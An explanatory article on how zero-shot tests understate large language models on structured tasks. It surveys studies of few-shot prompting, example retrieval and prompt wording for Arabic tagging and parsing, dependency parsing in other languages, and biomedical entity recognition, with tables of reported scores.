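# Evaluating in-context learning in large language models: what zero-shot tests miss

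## Zero-shot tests, in-context learning and the choices in a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next word or piece of a word well. After training, anyone can give the model a task by writing a prompt, which is the text the model receives, and reading what it produces next. Researchers use the term in-context learning when the model does a task from information in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

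To measure how well a model does a task, an evaluator puts each of a set of test items with known answers into a prompt and scores the output. Many evaluators use a zero-shot test, in which the prompt contains only an instruction and the test item, with no worked examples. A fuller prompt might have raised the score a great deal, left it unchanged or lowered it, yet people often take the zero-shot score as the model's ability. That interpretation is most doubtful for structured language tasks, whose output must follow a fixed scheme such as a parse tree, a set of labelled spans or a database query.

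### One sentence, prompted twice

Entity labelling, a common structured task, asks for the names in a text together with their types. A zero-shot prompt for it could look like this:

> List every person, organisation and place in the sentence, with its type.
>
> The Dutch embassy in Cairo hired Leila Haddad in March. →

Suppose the model continues with "The Dutch embassy in Cairo (organisation); Leila Haddad (person)". Most readers would accept this answer, but a program scores it against an answer key whose makers followed their own guidelines. The key has three entries: Dutch embassy (organisation), Cairo (place), Leila Haddad (person). If only exact matches count, Leila Haddad is the only correct output. Precision, the share of outputs that are right, is 1/2. Recall, the share of right answers found, is 1/3. The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.40 here.

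Now the evaluator adds two examples, each an input paired with its correct output:

> List every person, organisation and place in the sentence, with its type.
>
> The French consulate in Lagos closed on Friday. → French consulate (organisation); Lagos (place)
>
> Omar Aziz left the Swedish ministry in June. → Omar Aziz (person); Swedish ministry (organisation)
>
> The Dutch embassy in Cairo hired Leila Haddad in March. →

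The examples show that the answer key drops the article, ends the organisation before "in" and labels the city separately. A model that follows this pattern returns all three entries and scores 1.0. The sentence is invented, and it would take experiments to find out how often real models follow such a pattern. Still, it shows how examples can more than double a score just by conveying a labelling convention. A longer instruction ("leave out articles; label a city separately even inside a longer name") might have raised the score as much, so a difference between a bare prompt and one with examples does not by itself prove that the examples were necessary.

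### The three conditions

Brown, Mann and colleagues described the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot conditions in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The standard method was then fine-tuning, in which developers update a model's weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Brown and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied the prompt. In the zero-shot condition, the model received an instruction in ordinary language and no examples. The one-shot condition added one example, and the few-shot condition added as many as would fit in the context window, the maximum length of text the model could take in. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), usually enough for 10 to 100 examples, which the team drew at random from the task's training data. Context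 windows are now much larger, and researchers call prompts with about a hundred or more examples many-shot.

The effect of the examples varied widely from one dataset to the next, as four of GPT-3's results show (accuracy in per cent):

| Dataset | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | Factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
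| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag | Best ending to a story or set of instructions | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

For WebQuestions, where the score almost tripled, Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text. In LAMBADA, the right answer is always the last word of a sentence, but a bare passage doesn't indicate this, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations that are good English. The few-shot prompt recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank items, and the examples showed that one word goes in the blank. GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none. The smallest model in the series lost almost 20 points in the few-shot format that helped GPT-3. The zero-shot prompt also used a different layout from the other two, so the ten-point gain combines the effects of adding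 examples and reformatting.

Brown and colleagues called zero-shot testing "unfairly hard" in some cases. Their example was a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which would leave a person unsure what columns to include. But they also thought that one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, testing made the fairest comparison with people, who often get new tasks in that form.

### What a test without examples can measure

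Brown and colleagues counted all three conditions as in-context learning, because in each the model works out the task from its prompt. Other researchers use the term more narrowly. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning a task from a few examples. In the survey's formal version, the context *C* must contain *k* examples and may also contain an instruction, and the model chooses the candidate answer that scores highest given *C* and the test input. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes zero-shot prompting as involving no learning in the traditional sense.

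Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, define in-context learning more broadly, as any case in which earlier context makes later predictions better than the current input alone would allow. This includes following an instruction, playing a role and working out what a pronoun refers to. Under this definition, learning from labelled examples is one narrow variety, in which the useful context is a series of parallel input-output pairs. They add that instructions alone sometimes work nearly as well as examples, though combining the two often works better still.

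The broad sense is more convenient because it covers everything an evaluator can put into a prompt. In either sense, a zero-shot test cannot measure learning from examples, because it supplies none. It can measure how well a model follows instructions and uses what it learned in training, such as, in the embassy sentence, that Cairo is a city and that "list every" means giving a complete list. A zero-shot score does not show how much examples would change it. GPT-3's zero-shot scores on LAMBADA and HellaSwag were less than three points apart, but few-shot prompts raised its LAMBADA score by ten points and its HellaSwag score by less than half a point.

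When examples improve a model's score, they may have only helped it recognise a task it met in training, or the model may have learned a new task from the prompt. Brown and colleagues described a range of possibilities: recognising a familiar task, recognising it in an unfamiliar format, adapting to a particular style of a general task such as question answering, and learning a skill from nothing. They placed translation at the recognition end, since no one could learn French from a few dozen sentence pairs, and thought that unscrambling words or using made-up ones came closer to learning a new task. GPT-3's scores could not show which was happening in a given case. Telling them apart requires tasks whose rules appear nowhere in the training text. The distinction applies to instructions too. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) argues that an instruction helps a model recover a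 capacity it already has and does not teach it what a new task means.

### The score as a function of choices

The embassy example changed one thing, the list of examples. An evaluator makes several other decisions before any number appears, and it helps to write them all down:

$$s(M, i, E, h, f, r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r\big(M_h(f(i, E, x_j)),\; y_j\big)$$

Here *M* is the model, *i* the instruction and *E* the list of examples, including their number and order. The model settings *h* are choices made outside the prompt text: temperature (how much randomness goes into picking each word), reasoning effort and any constraint on the form of the output. The task formulation *f* presents the task as, for instance, labelling, multiple choice or code writing, and turns the instruction, the examples and a test input *x* into a finished prompt. The scoring rule *r* compares the output with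 the correct answer *y*. The formula averages over *n* test items. F1 normally pools its counts over the whole test set instead, but it still depends on the same variables.

A zero-shot test sets *E* to the empty list. It usually also fixes everything else at a single value, and those values affect the score. OpenAI's evaluation library *simple evals* lists the company's o3-mini model at 67.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with low reasoning effort and at 77.2% with high effort. The scoring rule can also be tuned. On multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues computed the probability GPT-3 gave each option and took the highest, normally after adjusting for length, rather than letting the model write an answer. On three datasets they instead divided each option's probability by its probability without the question, because that scored higher on their development data.

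Let *p* stand for one complete set of the evaluator's choices *i*, *E*, *h* and *f*, with the scoring rule held fixed. People then use the word "score" for three different quantities:

- the score under one prompt, *s*(*p*);
- the average of *s*(*p*) over a set of reasonable prompts;
- the best attainable score, the maximum of *s*(*p*) over all the prompts that someone could write.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) formally defined maximum and average performance for the case where only the wording of the instruction varies, and argued that the right measure depends on who is evaluating the model. A company building a single application can search for one good prompt, so it should compare models by their maximum scores. The developer of a general model should report the average, because its users will phrase their requests in many different ways. On a rhyming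 task, two models reached 0.74 with their best instruction but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) extend the maximum to cover the choice of examples as well as instructions, and argue that testing a model with one fixed prompt measures its performance with that prompt and does not fully characterise what it can do.

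A model's score under one prompt can be above or below its average across prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) documents both cases for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. With the default prompt, some models scored in the lower tail of their own range and others in the upper tail. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instruction beat the estimated average in 72.5% of cases. So a published zero-shot score may be higher than what a casual user would get from the model, but it can't be higher than the best attainable score.

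It is hard to say how much too low a score is, because no one can try every prompt. An evaluator can report only the best score among the prompts tried, and that score rises with the effort spent on elicitation, the attempt to get a model's best performance on a task. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), the average score of a Llama 2 chat model was 29.2 with one wording per query, 47.6 with the best of five and 54.9 with the best of eleven, and each extra wording added less than the one before. The best-of-five and best-of-eleven scores overstate what anyone could obtain in practice, because the best wording for each query was chosen after scoring. To avoid this, Mizrahi and colleagues advise choosing the prompt on one set of items and scoring it on another.

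### Why structured tasks are exposed

A multiple-choice prompt lists the options, so it specifies the form of the answer even if the model can't identify the correct option. But for entity labelling or parsing, an instruction alone leaves much of the annotation scheme unstated.

Much of that scheme is arbitrary. Whether "Dutch embassy" includes its article, and whether "Dutch" gets its own label, depends on the dataset's guidelines, which may differ between datasets. A model can't infer these choices from knowledge of the language. Unless it was trained on the dataset, it needs the guidelines or examples that follow them.

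The outputs are also long: a full grammatical analysis of a twenty-word sentence contains at least twenty decisions. If a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole analysis right only 36% of the time. Real errors are not independent. A model that misreads a convention repeats the error wherever the convention applies, so a single misreading does more damage than this calculation suggests.

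Strict scoring then counts small departures as complete misses. In the embassy example, the model found the organisation but marked too long a span of text. Exact matching counted this as two errors, an output that was not in the key and an entry in the key that the model had not produced.

The 0.40 is still accurate for a team that must add records to a database built on that key and sends the model only the bare instruction. But it does not show that the model cannot find organisations in a sentence. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested models zero-shot on 30 datasets and conceded that it can be difficult to tell whether the prompt or the model caused a poor result.

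### Why evaluators still test zero-shot

Wang and colleagues also listed the advantages of a zero-shot test, which requires no labelled examples, is simple to deploy, and checks whether a model can cope with tasks it has not seen. It also takes less computation, because fifty examples make a prompt many times longer than the test item, and the model must process the longer prompt for every item. Li (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Zero-shot Prompt Design for In-context Learning*, warns that examples bias the model's predictions, which does harm when the test items differ from the examples.

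The lack of labelled data is a good reason to test a model zero-shot when its users will have none. It is a weaker reason for a benchmark, because scoring already requires labelled items and the benchmark's designers could set some aside as examples.

The argument from ordinary use carries more weight, and it rests on a change in the models. Early models were base models, trained only to continue text. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* says that they could not handle a question on its own, so evaluators put examples in the prompt. Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) explains that the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) did this for every model when it launched its HELM benchmark. Developers have since trained their models further to follow instructions, and most people now just type a request. OpenAI's *simple evals* describes few-shot prompts as a carryover from base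 models and prefers simple zero-shot instructions, which it considers closer to realistic use. It combines them with chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Its results table still marks one column as three-shot, for DROP, a reading test scored by F1.

HELM's makers have also moved to zero-shot prompts. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) uses them because they make the tasks more challenging and because the models, all trained to follow instructions, "did not need few-shot prompting". These reasons are hard to reconcile, because if leaving out the examples makes a task harder, the examples were helping. The second reason holds only if "need" refers to answering at all, which is a much lower bar than answering as well as the model can.

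Benchmark operators' main argument for zero-shot tests is that they make models comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which governs a widely used index of model quality, lists zero-shot instructions among its four principles, along with identical conditions for all models. A shared prompt avoids the unfairness of each developer reporting results under a prompt of its own choosing, but it may not suit every model equally well. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested 27 prompt designs on language models that marked student work and found that the best design differed for every model. A ranking under one prompt may therefore differ from a ranking in which each model uses its best prompt.

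## Arabic tagging and parsing: choosing which examples to show

In written Arabic, conjunctions, prepositions and pronouns attach to neighbouring words, and the usual spelling leaves out most short vowels, so one string of letters can have several readings. In *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*, Adel, Alhafni and Habash (2026) tested four models released in 2025 on both tasks, first with instructions alone and then with up to ten examples. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B (Qwen3) have open weights, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash are proprietary. On one task, ten well-chosen examples raised Qwen3's score from 14.1% to 78.0%.

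### Two tasks and their scores

In the first task, tagging, the model receives a sentence from the Penn Arabic Treebank, a collection of news text with grammatical analyses by linguists, and must give 14 features for every word. Nine describe the word itself: part of speech, gender, number, case, state (roughly, whether a noun is definite, indefinite or possessed), person, aspect, mood and voice. Four more record prefixes such as "and" or "the", and the last records a pronoun attached to the end. For *blAdk*, "your homeland", the answer key lists a masculine plural noun in the genitive, possessed, with "your" attached.

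The main score, All Tags, is the percentage of words with all 14 features correct. Adel and colleagues also report Tag F1, which gives partial credit and here equals the average accuracy across the 14 features.

The second task is dependency parsing, which links the words of a sentence into a tree. Every word except the root, at the top of the tree, attaches to another word, its head, with a label for the relation. In "Mona reads old books", "reads" is the root, "Mona" attaches to it as subject and "books" as object, and "old" attaches to "books" as a modifier. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the percentage of words with both the right head and the right label. A parser that attached "old" to "reads" but got everything else right would score 75.

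The parsing sentences came from 13 genres, from early poetry to online news, and were annotated using CATiB, an Arabic-specific scheme with eight relation labels. In one condition, the model received words already split into grammatical units, so *blAdk* was given as "homeland" plus "your". In the raw-text condition, the model also had to split the words itself, and a wrong split causes errors in the parse tree.

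### How small errors compound

The zero-shot tagging prompt listed every feature and its allowed values with short descriptions, and the zero-shot parsing prompt included a page of attachment rules. Even so, All Tags scores on the development data, which researchers use to choose a set-up before the final test, were only 8.9 for Llama 4 Scout, 14.1 for Qwen3, 39.9 for GPT-5.2 and 48.4 for Gemini 3 Flash. CAMeL Tools, a supervised tagger (one trained on labelled sentences for this one task), scored 96.2.

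The partial-credit scores were much closer together, at 81.9, 82.8, 89.7 and 92.6 for the four models and 99.6 for CAMeL Tools. Most of the difference between the two measures is arithmetic. If each of Gemini's 14 features were right 92.6% of the time, independently of the others, all 14 would be right for

$$0.926^{14} \approx 0.34$$

or 34% of words. The real figure was 48.4% because errors cluster. A model that mistakes a noun for a verb will probably also get the word's case, person, mood and voice wrong, whereas it may get everything right for a simple preposition. When several errors fall on the same word, they spoil one word instead of several.

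Adel and colleagues report each feature's accuracy separately on the test data, so we can estimate how much the errors overlap. If Gemini's zero-shot errors on the 14 features were independent, its All Tags score would be the product of the 14 accuracies, 36%. If every error fell on words where the weakest feature was already wrong, the score would equal that feature's accuracy, 79.6%. The actual score is 48.8%, closer to the result for independent errors.

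GPT-5.2's results suggest one source of clustering. Its accuracy on four of the five features for attached elements was between 87.6% and 89.7% zero-shot, and above 99.5% with ten examples. The prompt allowed both "0" (nothing attached) and "na" (not applicable) in the prefix slots but did not explain when to use each. The answer key uses "0" for ordinary words and "na" for punctuation. A model that wrote "0" for a comma would get several features wrong at once, even if it had correctly identified the comma as having no prefixes. If this is what happened, a single example could correct the error on every comma in the test set.

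Compounding also magnifies improvements. Ten examples raised Gemini's average feature accuracy on the test data by 5.5 points, from 93.0 to 98.5, and its All Tags score by 37.8 points. Both figures describe the same outputs, so how much a zero-shot test understates a model depends on which score is used.

### Similar, random and dissimilar examples

Example retrieval means choosing the most similar examples from a labelled pool for each test item. Researchers also use it for entity labelling and database queries. Adel and colleagues compared two ways to measure similarity, one based on characters and one on meaning. The character-level measure, chrF++, counts the short runs of letters, words and word pairs that two sentences share. It suits Arabic because words with the same prefix, ending or stem share letters even when the words differ. For the meaning-based measure, a smaller Arabic model,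 CAMeLBERT, turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), and the search picks the sentences whose vectors point in the direction closest to that of the test sentence. Both methods compare only the input sentences, so the test answers don't affect which examples are chosen.

The team also tried random examples and, as a control, the least similar sentences in the pool by either measure. They ran the whole comparison on Qwen3 with one, three, five and ten examples. Its development scores with one and ten were:

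| Examples | All Tags, one | All Tags, ten | LAS, one | LAS, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar in meaning | 16.5 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 36.4 |
| Least similar in characters | 21.4 | 23.9 | 29.7 | 34.2 |
| Random | 45.0 | 65.9 | 46.3 | 62.2 |
| Most similar in meaning | 59.2 | 76.0 | 59.2 | 72.5 |
| Most similar in characters | 59.5 | 78.0 | 61.5 | 74.0 |

Without examples, Qwen3 scored 14.1 on All Tags and 28.9 on LAS. One random example added 30.9 points to All Tags, one similar example added 45.4, and ten similar examples added 63.9. A single similar example did as well as five random ones.

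The dissimilar examples test whether examples help mainly by showing the layout of the answer. If so, dissimilar examples should help about as much as the others, because they have the same layout. But Qwen3 scored much lower with ten dissimilar examples than with one random example. This control is imperfect because a sentence that shares almost no letters with the test item may be very short or odd, such as a row of numbers, and so illustrate few of the common conventions.

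Random examples are the fairer comparison, since they are typical sentences chosen without regard to the test item. Ten random examples accounted for 51.8 of the 63.9 points Qwen3 gained on All Tags, and choosing examples by similarity added the other 12.1. On LAS, random examples added 33.3 points and similarity added another 11.8. So most of the improvement came from seeing how the treebank handles ordinary sentences. Part of the extra gain from similarity may come from copying, because news stories repeat names and stock phrases, and a similar sentence can contain the same word with its answer.

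### Results for all four models

Adel and colleagues then fixed the best set-up, ten examples chosen by chrF++, and ran every model on the test data. Gains are in brackets:

| Model | All Tags | LAS, words already split | LAS, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.7 → 57.4 (+49.7) | 28.3 → 67.4 (+39.1) | 23.8 → 66.0 (+42.2) |
| Qwen3 | 13.9 → 76.5 (+62.6) | 26.9 → 73.8 (+46.9) | 24.1 → 68.8 (+44.7) |
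| GPT-5.2 | 39.7 → 86.2 (+46.5) | 72.8 → 85.0 (+12.2) | 60.1 → 84.1 (+24.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.8 → 86.6 (+37.8) | 78.3 → 88.2 (+9.9) | 68.4 → 85.3 (+16.9) |
| Best supervised system | 96.3 | 89.3 | 86.0 |

The zero-shot scores were misleading about the gaps between models as well as about how well each model could perform. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini by nine points on All Tags without examples and by less than half a point with them. On parsing with words already split, Llama 4 Scout scored slightly higher than Qwen3 without examples but more than six points lower with them.

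The raw-text gains were larger for the two proprietary models, partly because examples also show where to split words. GPT-5.2's F1 for splitting rose from 93.7 to 98.2. The open models improved much more at splitting, with Llama 4 Scout rising from 49.5 to 87.8 and Qwen3 from 51.2 to 84.9. Even with examples, Gemini's output differed from the answer key in 228 places in a sample of 500 sentences, and 128 of these were words that did not occur in the input, some of them English or Chinese.

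Adel and colleagues also gave each model its own predicted tags before it parsed raw news text. With ten examples, this raised LAS by 2.3 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.6 for Gemini, but lowered it by 2.2 for Llama 4 Scout. These effects are small compared with those of the examples.

The annotation scheme mattered more. On news sentences annotated under Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme shared across many languages, ten examples raised Gemini's LAS from 54.7 to only 64.2. Its accuracy on complete tag sets rose from 66.1 to 77.7, a much smaller gain than under the Arabic-specific scheme, though it also started higher.

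### What the examples cost

These results show that the zero-shot scores were far below what the models could do from a prompt. The true gap is probably wider than the table shows, because Qwen3's scores were still rising at ten examples, the most the team tried, and the other three models used a set-up tuned on Qwen3 that may not have been their best. Selecting the set-up did not inflate the gains, because the team scored it on separate test data.

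But the examples supplied a lot of outside information. Each test sentence had its own ten, so the tagging prompts together used 7,650 different labelled sentences from a pool of 15,000, and the parsing prompts used 6,120 of 9,397. Anyone with that much labelled text can train a dedicated system instead. One such system, CAMeL Tools, was almost ten points better at tagging. It tagged the test set in just over a minute at no charge, while Gemini with ten examples took nearly 27 hours and cost $108.

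The score with retrieved examples therefore depends on the model, the search method and the labelled pool. It is a poor guide to how well the model would do for someone with a new annotation scheme and no labelled data. A score with random examples is closer to that situation, because the same ten randomly drawn sentences can serve every test item, and annotators can label them in an afternoon. Judging from Qwen3, using random examples would recover roughly three-quarters or more of the gain.

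Longer prompts do not always cost more. GPT-5.2's bill for tagging rose from $60 to $146 with ten examples, but Gemini's bill for raw-text parsing fell from $85 to $62, and its running time fell by a third. This may be because the examples shortened Gemini's reasoning before it answered.

The supervised systems' lead also depended on the parser's settings. Gemini with examples in its prompt beat the existing parser, CamelParser2.0, by 88.2 to 87.5 when the words were already split. That parser allowed exactly one root per input, although 545 of the 1,918 test inputs had several. Adel and colleagues removed the restriction without retraining the parser, and its score rose to 89.3, so a comparison that tuned only the language model's prompt would have wrongly put Gemini ahead.

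Some of the remaining gap in tagging comes from conventions that even ten examples did not convey. For instance, the Arabic word for "students" is feminine singular in form but masculine plural in function. The answer key records the form, but Gemini often gave the function. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) describes the same problem in a 25-sentence test of GPT-4o-mini, where many apparent tagging errors were defensible answers that broke a convention.

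### Parsing by prompting in other languages

Examples produced large gains in earlier models too. In *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) had GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter base model, label the part of speech of each word in English sentences. Its accuracy was about 17% without examples and 83.6% with ten random ones. The best and worst of five random sets differed by 4.8 points, so testing with only one set can overestimate or underestimate accuracy.

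Blevins and colleagues also asked whether the model was learning from the examples or recognising a task from its training. They found many treebank entries in its training text, though none from their test set. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, accuracy fell to 62.0%, still far above chance, so the model could learn new names for the categories from the prompt. When they shuffled the real labels, so that "noun" might stand for verbs, accuracy fell to 41.4%. In most of its errors, the model gave the word's true label, following its training rather than the examples.

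Three studies from 2026 show how much the gain in parsing varies. Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank*, tested five city dialects and Standard Arabic. Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026), in *AfriSUD*, covered nine African languages, and Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, worked on English. The table gives LAS for one model from each:

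| Study | Model | Zero-shot | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abo Mokh and colleagues, Arabic varieties | Gemini | 72.0 | 87.3 |
| Buzaaba and colleagues, African languages | GPT-5.2 | 16.5 | 52.5 |
| Afridi and colleagues, English | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.9 | 73.2 |

The dialect experiment produced large gains with only 4,200 training sentences, averaging about six words each, so such gains do not require a pool of 15,000. A supervised parser still scored higher on the development data, at 88.9 to 87.3.

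The African treebanks follow a scheme that often makes auxiliaries and other function words the heads of their phrases, whereas the better-known UD usually attaches them to content words. A model that defaulted to UD would get many heads wrong however well it could otherwise parse the sentence, which may explain part of GPT-5.2's very low zero-shot score. It can't explain the whole shortfall, since the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 59.2 with five examples. In the four languages where two people independently annotated enough text, their agreement ranged from 76.0 to 94.7 LAS. For the small model Gemma-3-12B, fine-tuning scored 24.1 points higher than prompting with five examples.

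The evidence that examples greatly improve parsing is weakest for English. Afridi and colleagues tested two models, and three fixed examples added only about two and a half points for each. Three examples chosen by meaning brought both models to 70.5. The best method, which picked sentences of suitable length with a similar pattern of parts of speech, brought them to 72.4 and 73.2, against 88.0 for a supervised parser. This method needed 12,544 labelled sentences and a separate tagger to find the patterns, so they call their setting "supervised in-context parsing". The gains of eight to ten points are far below Qwen3's on Arabic but close to those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini on words already split. English treebanks are public, so the models may have learned much of the annotation scheme in training.

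The most pessimistic zero-shot result comes from *Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing* (Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025), which compared open models on English and other languages with baselines that don't use the words themselves. One baseline, which attaches each word to the next, finds the right head for 34.4% of English words. Llama 3.1 70B, the best model on English, reached 39.7%, and on Hindi no model beat the baselines. Ezquerro and colleagues concluded that there was no prospect of accurate zero-shot parsing with open models.

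Afridi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on a later release of the same English treebank. With their zero-shot prompt, it got 75.7% of heads right. The model is similar in size to Llama 3.1 and appeared within months of it. Their prompt numbered the words, listed the permitted labels and asked for a simple record for each word. Ezquerro and colleagues asked for a ten-column table and gave one short example of the format, but didn't list the labels. The models and scoring details also differ, but the 36-point gap suggests that the prompt caused much of the earlier failure. Ezquerro and colleagues acknowledged that better prompts might help. In preliminary experiments for *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025) found that accuracy rose when they asked for parts of speech first, then heads, then relations.

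Ginn and Palmer (2025), in *LLM Dependency Parsing with Symbolic Rules*, tested whether better instructions could replace examples in eight languages, most with little labelled text. They gave GPT-4o one of three aids: grammar rules the model had written from five labelled sentences, a list of the relations each word had entered into in the training data, or the official annotation guidelines. They combined each aid with zero, three or five examples chosen by chrF++. All three aids raised the scores when there were no examples, but none helped when there were five.

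The guidelines that human annotators work from helped less than the rules or the word lists. Ginn and Palmer suggest that GPT-4o may have failed to apply what it read, or that the guidelines may assume knowledge of the language that the model lacked. For seven of the languages, the pool held between 182 and 1,429 sentences. Even so, Gemini 2.0 Flash with five examples and the word lists beat the best supervised parser on Komi Zyrian, a language of Russia, by 65.9 to 65.6 LAS. On Bambara, however, it was almost 20 points behind.

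## Named entity recognition: written guidelines and hundreds of examples

Named entity recognition (NER) is the usual research name for entity labelling, the task in the embassy example. The standard measure is the strict F1 from that example, called exact-span F1 because an answer's boundaries and type must match the key. Some researchers also report a relaxed F1, which accepts any answer that has the right type and overlaps the right text. If the relaxed score is much higher, the model often finds the right entity but marks too much or too little text. Researchers often multiply F1 by 100, so the embassy answer's 0.40 becomes 40.

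Ginn and Palmer found that written guidelines did not improve GPT-4o's parsing when the prompt also had five examples. Named entity recognition allows a fuller comparison of guidelines with examples, because researchers have put whole annotation manuals and as many as 500 examples into prompts.

### Medical text without examples

Nagar, Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are not Zero-Shot Reasoners for Biomedical Information Extraction*, tested three open models on medical NER and classification: Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, and BioMistral-7B, a model adapted to medicine. They started from a plain instruction and then tried several additions:

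- chain of thought, which for NER meant giving each entity a generic label such as "body part" and then refining it to one of the dataset's own labels;
- self-consistency, which samples several lines of reasoning and takes a majority vote;
- retrieval-augmented generation, which searches PubMed abstracts or Wikipedia for related passages and adds them to the prompt.

They also constrained the output so that the models could produce only answers of the required form.

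With plain prompting, F1 for entities and their types was 2.2 for BioMistral, 5.2 for the smaller Llama and 5.8 for the larger one. Chain of thought lowered the two small models' scores but raised the large model's to 7.3, the highest on this measure. When only the spans had to be right, the best score was 10.6, whereas specialised systems reach up to 90 on biomedical benchmarks. Nagar and colleagues concluded that plain prompting consistently beats the more complex techniques, which was true of all three models on classification but not of the largest model on NER.

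None of these techniques gives the model information about the annotation scheme. A Wikipedia passage about a disease doesn't show whether the annotators included the adjective in front of its name. Nagar and colleagues similarly suggest that structured tasks depend more on understanding the task's requirements than on broad knowledge. Their results are good evidence that extra reasoning and background reading don't fix poor zero-shot performance, but they don't show how well the same models would do if given the scheme.

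The team deliberately left out examples. Privacy rules keep medical records scarce, clinicians have little time to annotate even a few, and example retrieval needs a large labelled pool. A fixed set of examples would not need a pool, but the team argued that the results would then depend on which examples it chose, and the study would mostly measure prompt engineering.

The argument that annotated data is scarce holds for a hospital with a new question and no annotated records. The argument about prompt engineering is weaker, because Mizrahi and colleagues found that scores also depend on how an instruction is worded.

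### Ten examples at a time

An earlier study did use examples, and the large model still performed worse than the small ones. In *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (2022), Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues gave GPT-3 and three small models the same 100 labelled sentences. The small models, from the BERT family, label each word in a sentence instead of writing out an answer, and the team fine-tuned them on all 100 sentences. For GPT-3, the team retrieved up to ten of the most similar labelled sentences for each test item. They chose the prompt's wording and the number of examples using only the 100 sentences, and biased GPT-3's output towards words in the test sentence.

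Across five datasets of diseases, chemicals and genes, GPT-3 averaged 51.5, while the small models averaged between 67.1 and 68.2. Much of the shortfall came from sentences with nothing to label. In one of the disease datasets, up to half the sentences mention no disease, so the right answer for them is an empty list. When the team removed those sentences, GPT-3's score rose from 43.6 to 59.8. The score of RoBERTa, one of the small models, rose only from 67.7 to 70.4.

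A follow-up experiment by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suggests why. They took a prompt with two examples and added a third that contained no disease. The probability that GPT-3 gave to an empty answer rose from 19.4% to 49.1% for sentences without a disease, but also from 15.8% to 40.9% for sentences that mentioned one. GPT-3 had learned that empty answers were common, but it had learned very little about when to give one. A model that labels word by word doesn't face this problem in the same form, because it handles a sentence without diseases by labeling each word "none".

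The comparison favoured fine-tuning in one respect, because GPT-3's small context window limited it to ten examples at a time, while the small models learned from all 100. The team also didn't run GPT-3 without examples, so the study can't show how much the ten examples helped. It does show that GPT-3, a 2020 base model, still performed worse with examples than a small fine-tuned model.

### Adding rules step by step

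In *Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built up a prompt in stages and scored GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at each stage on two datasets. In the first, the models had to mark medical problems, treatments and tests in synthetic hospital discharge summaries. In the second, they had to mark four types of entity in vaccine safety reports, with separate types for nervous-system and other adverse events.

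The first prompt described the task and asked the model to return the text with tags around each entity. The team then added definitions of the types together with rules from the annotation guidelines, such as marking only complete noun or adjective phrases. Next came rules that they wrote after studying the models' mistakes on the training data, for instance that a consultation is not a test. Finally they added one or five randomly chosen examples. The table gives exact F1, with relaxed F1 in brackets:

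| Prompt | GPT-3.5, summaries | GPT-4, summaries | GPT-3.5, vaccine reports | GPT-4, vaccine reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and format | 39.3 (63.4) | 51.4 (80.4) | 22.7 (28.8) | 40.8 (58.3) |
| Plus definitions and guidelines | 42.8 (70.7) | 52.3 (82.7) | 29.7 (35.9) | 49.5 (66.0) |
| Plus rules from errors | 43.6 (71.9) | 52.6 (83.8) | 33.1 (43.1) | 50.0 (68.6) |
| Plus one example | 46.8 (77.9) | 53.2 (84.9) | 40.1 (53.1) | 52.2 (69.0) |
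| Plus five examples | 49.3 (79.4) | 59.3 (86.1) | 47.4 (67.6) | 54.2 (73.6) |

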